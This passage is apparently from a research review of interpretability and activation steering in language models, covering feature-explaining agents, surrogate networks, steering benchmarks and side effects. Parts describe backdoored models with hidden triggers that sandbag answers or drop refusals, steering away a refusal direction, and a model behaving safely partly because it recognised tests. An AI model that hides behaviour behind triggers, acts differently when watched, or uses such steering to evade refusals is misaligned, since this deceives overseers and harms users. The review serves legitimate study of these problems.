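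One example may explain the difference. The single-pass explanation of a feature was "negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", which did not activate the feature, and its explanation was that the feature responds to "can't". If the corpus examples contain mostly "can't", the broader explanation predicts the feature's activity on them well. But many of the sentences that a language model writes from that explanation will use other contractions and fail to activate the feature. The averages come from only ten features per layer, and in one layer SAGE's generative accuracy was only 0.23.

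*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tested more features. For each explanation, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and scores the results on seven measures. It then revises the explanation up to four times. A revised explanation ranked highest for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

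These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because each original explanation is compared with several revisions. If there are four revisions and all five explanations are equally good, a revision will rank first 80% of the time by chance. The agent also writes separate prompts for each explanation, so an explanation that covers only part of what activates a feature can do well on its own test. MAIA's pooled prompts guarded against this better.

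Individual cases are more persuasive. One feature's original explanation was about technology and troubleshooting, but the revisions identified informal French. For another feature, explanations about computer code and about medical research did equally well, so the agent reported that the feature has several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) similarly criticises most methods for writing one description per neuron, which assumes that a single concept dominates its behaviour.

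Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, made near misses part of the score. Their agent, DAFI, measures *coverage*, the share of matching prompts that activate the feature, and *boundary rejection*, the share of closely related but non-matching prompts that don't. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$S = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{rejection}}{\text{coverage} + \text{rejection}}$$

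An explanation with full coverage but only 50% rejection scores 67%, less than the ordinary average of 75%. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. The comparison favors DAFI because it repeatedly revises its explanation using the same measures. The score can also miss a second, unrelated meaning. If a feature responds to both cats and computer code, the explanation "words for cats" can still score well on prompts about kittens and dogs, because those prompts are unlikely to contain code.

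DAFI can also work without corpus examples. It puts every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the feature. The final explanations scored 88.5%, slightly below the 91.4% DAFI scored when it started from corpus examples. Short templates can't directly show how a feature depends on longer context, so the agent has to find that out in its later tests.

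All these agents read activations from the network itself. Their explanations may help people predict what a feature will do, but the agents still need the network to find and test those explanations.

### Can one network stand in for another?

Someone without access to a closed network might optimise inputs on a *surrogate*, an open network used in its place, and hope that they drive the corresponding feature in the closed one. Cardoso and colleagues argue that a surrogate cannot help with SAE latents because latents are specific to each model.

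A latent in one network has no ready-made counterpart in another. An attacker who wants a model to give a forbidden answer can aim for the same answer in any other model, but latent 500 in one autoencoder does not correspond to latent 500 in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that even a single model has no single correct set of latents. It uses a second autoencoder to split latents into smaller parts. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One network's latent could therefore correspond to several latents in another.

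But a surrogate doesn't need a matching latent. Bashivan and colleagues did not need a unit in AlexNet that behaved like a V4 site, because they fitted a weighted combination of many units. A researcher could do the same for a latent $z$ in a closed network:

$$\hat z(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations in the open network, and the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to activations that the closed network's developer has released. The researcher could then optimise an input on the open network and ask the developer to test it on the closed one. This could work if the open network represents the same information in a similar form, even if the two networks divide that information into latents differently.

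Experiments on vision networks suggest that some inputs computed using one network also work on another. In Fel and colleagues' tests, a second network often recognised the class that an image was computed for, especially when the image looked natural. Output classes are an easier case than hidden features, however, because both networks learned the same class labels from people, who don't provide such labels for hidden features.

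Pierzchlewicz and colleagues' results are more discouraging. They fitted two designs of encoding model to the same V4 neurons, so it was clear which units matched, yet images computed with one design worked much less well on the other. Using two surrogates might help, since agreement between two encoding models was a good sign in Antonello and colleagues' experiments on brain voxels.

Two features can also agree perfectly on ordinary data and still have different best inputs, as the earlier two-pixel formulas $x_1 + x_2$ and $3x_1 - x_2$ do. A high correlation between two features across a large corpus therefore doesn't guarantee that inputs optimised for one will also drive the other.

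A direct test would take pairs of latents, one from each of two language models, that respond similarly to the same corpus. It would optimise texts for one latent in each pair and measure how strongly they activate the other. The second latent's strongest corpus passages would provide a benchmark for a strong response, and texts optimised for unrelated latents would show how much of the effect is specific to the pair. The same controls would work for a predictor fitted to a large model's features. The text optimisers and agents described above don't test whether a predictor can stand in for the network, because they use the target network's own activations.

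### Digital twins and interpretability

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) discusses how neuroscience could contribute to safer AI, and digital twins are an important part of its proposals. It proposes applying the interpretability methods developed for artificial networks to digital twins of the brain, but does not suggest fitting twins to AI systems.

A twin is itself an artificial network, so researchers can read all its activations, switch off parts of it and edit its internal values, which they can't do in an animal. Biological vision is much harder to fool with adversarial examples than artificial networks are. Mineault and colleagues hope to learn from a good enough twin how the brain resists these examples, so that engineers could later build the same resistance into AI systems.

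They also recommend transferring methods from neuroscience to AI, but they single out the analysis of dynamical systems and of wiring diagrams as neglected. They list the search for preferred stimuli as something both fields already do, with inception loops in neuroscience and activation maximisation in AI. They point out that many neuroscience methods exist to deal with noisy and incomplete recordings, a problem that AI researchers don't have. This supports the view that researchers have little need for an encoding model of a network with open weights.

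Training makes a digital twin's outputs match the recorded responses, but it doesn't force the intermediate steps to match the brain's. Two twins could predict a neuron equally well and compute the prediction differently. If researchers found a mechanism for robust vision inside a twin, they would still have to test whether the animal's brain uses it, by recording from the cells involved or stimulating them.

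## Does an input that drives a feature also steer what the network does?

It can, but a strong activation is poor evidence of a strong effect on the output. Earlier layers determine which inputs activate a feature, and later layers determine what its activation changes. Suppose a network holds two internal numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and computes the score of some output word as

$$y = 0.01\,h_1 + h_2$$

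An optimised text raises the chosen feature, $h_1$, from 0 to 10 and also happens to raise $h_2$ from 0 to 5. The word's score rises from 0 to 5.1, but $h_1$ contributes only 0.1 of that. An experimenter who can change only the input might wrongly attribute the whole increase to $h_1$.

### The input side and the output side

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two sides separately for SAE latents of Gemma 2. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most directly promotes in the output. The *input score* is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they amplified the latent on a neutral prompt, found the listed token that now ranked highest among the model's predictions, and calculated

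$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$ over its value without amplification.

One latent in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no recognisable effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

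In random samples of 100 latents per layer, latents in the early layers typically had high input scores, while those in the last third of the layers typically had high output scores. Few latents scored highly on both. Both scores were low in the middle layers, but latents there may still affect other features instead of promoting particular words.

The text that activates a feature can also differ in meaning from the text it promotes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that responds to text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". To test how well a description captured a feature's effect on output, they generated text while amplifying that feature or one of two random others, then asked a language model which of the three sets of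 text matched the description. For one group of Gemma 2 features, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating texts and 57% with descriptions based on promoted tokens, compared with 33% for guessing. Descriptions based on activating texts were usually better for predicting which texts activate a feature. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best.

The group also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents and unrelated for 13%. For the rest, one description broadened or completed the other. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so mismatches are probably more common among latents in general.

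Knowing how a latent affects the network's output can help to find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents for which Neuronpedia had no activating text, and built prompts from the words that each latent promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream (the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to), but only 9% of those in the feed-forward blocks. In most successful cases, a single suitable token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

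### Changing the input or changing the activations

A researcher can steer a network through its input by finding a text that drives the feature and giving it to the network. Anyone can then use that text, even on a model whose internals they can't access. But every word affects many features at once. In the example, the text raised $h_2$ as well as $h_1$.

*Activation steering* leaves the text alone and adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations $h_t$ of one layer, usually at every token $t$:

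$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ can be any number. For an SAE latent, $v$ is the direction the autoencoder uses to write the latent back into the activations. Without an autoencoder, researchers often set $v$ to the *difference in means*, which is the average activation over texts that express a concept minus the average over texts that don't. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives the example of harmful and harmless prompts.

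Instead of adding a fixed amount, a researcher can hold a latent at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this by editing the latent, decoding the result and adding back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Because decoding is linear, everything except the edited latent cancels out. If $z_i$ is the latent's current activation and $d_i$ its direction, the new activations are

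$$h + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i$$

Setting $\alpha$ to a high value drives the latent, and setting it to zero removes the latent's contribution.

Activation steering can push a feature beyond the values that inputs produce. In the example, raising $h_1$ by 10 adds 0.1 to the word's score, but raising it by 500 adds 5. If no text raises $h_1$ above 10, the second result is weak evidence about the feature's normal role.

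Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a more general version of this point. Each prompt produces one list of activations, so prompts cover only isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering direction almost surely leads to a point that no prompt reaches exactly. Even if someone chooses the direction to match a prompt's activations at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

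A prompt could have the same practical effect without exactly matching the steered activations, so Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts on three open models. The closest prompts they found still produced activations far from the steered ones. This supports their warning that causing a behaviour by steering activations doesn't show that a user could cause it with a prompt. But their argument is about internal states, and it doesn't rule out such a prompt because different internal states can produce the same text.

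*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) derives the exact condition under which a steering edit and a prompt make the same change to a token's activations. This condition depends on the token's current activations, so an edit that matches the prompt at one token may not match it at another. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that popular steering methods don't reproduce what prompts do inside the model. Methods that learn a different strength for each token come closer and steer better, though prompting still works better for complex instructions.

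### Searching for text that changes behaviour

Two other tasks in Graham and colleagues' ContextBench target the model's output instead of a latent. The first uses 500 short stories. In each, the method may rewrite one sentence to make the model continue the story with a less natural word instead of the obvious one. The optimisers maximised the difference between the two words' *logits*, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Raising this difference by 2 multiplies the odds of the desired word relative to the obvious one by about 7.4.

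GPT-4o, with no access to the model's internals, did best on this task, but it had a large advantage because it saw the whole story and knew the desired word. EPO-Assist, in which GPT-4o was not told the desired word, did slightly better than plain EPO. GCG produced no sentence fluent enough to count. For changes this simple, telling a capable language model what the story should lead to works at least as well as following a gradient.

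For the second task, Graham and colleagues used ten models trained to behave abnormally under a hidden condition. Some gave deliberately wrong answers to science questions, one produced hostile text, and others complied with requests they would normally refuse. The method had to recover the condition from the behaviour alone. The optimisers maximised the logits of tokens that belong to the behaviour.

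EPO and GCG rarely recovered the condition. When it was a single token, EPO recovered it in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with samples of about 50 texts. Neither method recovered any condition of two or three tokens, probably because a search that swaps one token at a time gets no signal until the whole phrase is present. Both also failed on a broader condition that many different texts could satisfy. In some models EPO produced the behaviour without finding the condition, so eliciting a behaviour doesn't always reveal what normally causes it. The published recovery rates cover only these two methods and don't show whether prompting without internal access would have done better.

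Choosing a better feature made a big difference. In a further test on one model, Graham and colleagues trained a *probe*, a linear classifier, to detect the condition from the model's activations. They then used EPO to drive the probe's direction instead of the output. The resulting texts resembled the real condition and produced the wrong answers nearly every time. This is the most direct evidence in ContextBench that an input optimised for an internal feature can change behaviour. However, training the probe required examples of the condition, which an outside investigator usually wouldn't have. The texts may also have changed the answers through features other than the one the probe measured.

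### How well does activation steering work?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts, using versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so a response that mentions the concept but ignores the instruction gets no credit.

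The same benchmark measures how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
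| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering. Choosing SAE latents for how well they detect concepts raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving their steering. These large-scale results show that a direction that tracks a concept may have little effect on whether the model expresses it. With every method, stronger steering made the responses follow the instruction less well.

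Choosing latents by their effect on the output works better. On Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, and reached steering scores of 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAE latents in these layers. Arad and colleagues' own rerun without the selection scored 0.293 and 0.387, so much of the gap has other causes. Compared with that rerun, the selection improved the scores by 86% and 21%. The selection also removed many concepts from the test, possibly the harder ones, while the other methods' scores cover all of them.

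*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tested the same selection rule on three models. Average scores rose from 0.133 to 0.233, from 0.171 to 0.292, and from 0.142 to 0.255, gains of 71% to 80%. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that steering with more of the top-ranked latents stopped helping after a point, because some of them had little effect or worked against the goal.

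Better labels may matter as much as the output score. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to the tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Steering with these latents scored close to LoRA, and selecting them without the output score reduced performance only modestly. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so some of the improvement probably came from simpler concepts. Prompting still scored higher than steering. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a controlled form of damage to the model.

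In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 23 methods and a wider set of side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusal. On both sizes of Gemma 2, every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had greater side effects overall. These included the methods that use a separate strength for each token, which *Steer Like the LLM* had found to compare well with prompting on AxBench. Steering often still worked with prompts in other languages, but the side effects tended to be worse.

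Researchers who study a model rather than deploy it may accept such side effects. Mishra and colleagues mention Anthropic's tests of Claude 4.5, which gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When Anthropic steered the model to be less aware of being tested, unsafe behaviour increased, reaching a rate of 8% in one trial. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. But steering can also weaken safe behaviour by disrupting the model generally, so the evidence would be much weaker if steering in random directions with the same strength had a similar effect.

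These benchmarks provide little evidence of how well steering works on the strongest current models. Nearly all the scores above come from Gemma 2, which is small by comparison. In Wu and colleagues' tests, prompting improved far more than the steering methods did from the 2-billion-parameter version to the 9-billion-parameter version.

### How selective is the effect?

Bashivan and colleagues could raise the response of one V4 site, but many of the other recorded sites still responded. Steering in language models has similar off-target effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured how steering one safety-related behaviour affects others, and found that the effects depend heavily on the behaviour being steered. Changing a model's tendency to refuse requests affected nearly everything else measured, but reasoning scores changed by less than 2% in every case.

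In V4 experiments, researchers count activity at another recording site as an off-target effect, whether or not it matters to the animal. In language models, they usually measure changes in behaviour instead. Some of those changes are unavoidable, because a model steered to discuss war will also mention weapons.

The closest published equivalent of a selectivity score is the matrix in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). Each row is a steered behaviour, each column is one of 67 measured behaviours, and each entry $M_{ij}$ shows how behaviour $j$ changes as the steering of behaviour $i$ gets stronger. The researchers first determined how far they could steer each behaviour before the text broke down. A simple selectivity score could then be

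$$\frac{|M_{ii}|}{\sum_j |M_{ij}|}$$

If steering changes the chosen behaviour by 2 and each of the other 66 by 0.1, the score is only 23%, because many small effects add up. Measurement noise would add up in the same way, so a real score would need a correction for it.

The tests of text optimisers described earlier measured how strongly a text activated the chosen latent, but not how many others it activated. Researchers could easily measure this because they can read every latent, but Bashivan and colleagues' softmax score would need to be changed. With the target at 3 and 16,383 other latents at 0, that score would be only about 0.001, even though the text activates only the target. A fairer test would compare the optimised text with ordinary passages that activate the target equally strongly, and count how many other latents each one activates.

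### Driving a feature, then blocking it

To claim that an input changes behaviour through a particular feature, a researcher needs to drive the feature with the input and then block it while the same input is present. Let $y_0$ be the output score for an ordinary text, $y_1$ the score for the text that drives the feature, and $y_2$ the score for that second text with the feature held at its ordinary level. The share of the effect that depends on the feature is

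$$\frac{y_1 - y_2}{y_1 - y_0}$$

In the example at the start of the section, blocking $h_1$ lowers the word's score from 5.1 to 5, so 2% of the text's effect came through $h_1$ and the other 98% through $h_2$. Activation steering alone can't measure this share. It shows whether the feature can change the output, but not whether the feature made this particular text effective.

The test needs two controls. Blocking any feature might disrupt the model, so the researcher should also block other features that are equally active on the same text. The researcher should also block the target feature on ordinary texts to check that the model still works normally.

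A negative result, where blocking a feature leaves the output unchanged, is harder to interpret than a positive one. Suppose the output score is the larger of two features' activations, and the text raises both to 5. Blocking either feature leaves the score at 5, while blocking both lowers it to 0. Both features contribute to the behaviour, but each can replace the other. This can happen with SAE latents, because an autoencoder may divide one concept among several of them.

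Arditi and colleagues, cited by Mishra and colleagues, found a single direction in the residual stream that can induce or suppress refusal in chat models. Suppressing it stops a model from refusing harmful requests, which indicates that these refusals depend on that direction. This comes close to testing whether an input that drives a feature also steers the network, but the requests were ordinary prompts rather than text that an optimiser had written to drive a chosen feature.

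ContextBench's probe experiment would be a good place to try the full test. Researchers could take the texts that made the model answer incorrectly, remove the probe's direction from the model's activations, and ask the same questions again. If the answers became correct, and removing other directions did not correct them, the texts must have worked at least partly through that direction. If the answers stayed wrong, the probe had probably found a direction that indicates the condition without causing the behaviour, or the model also carries the same information in other directions.
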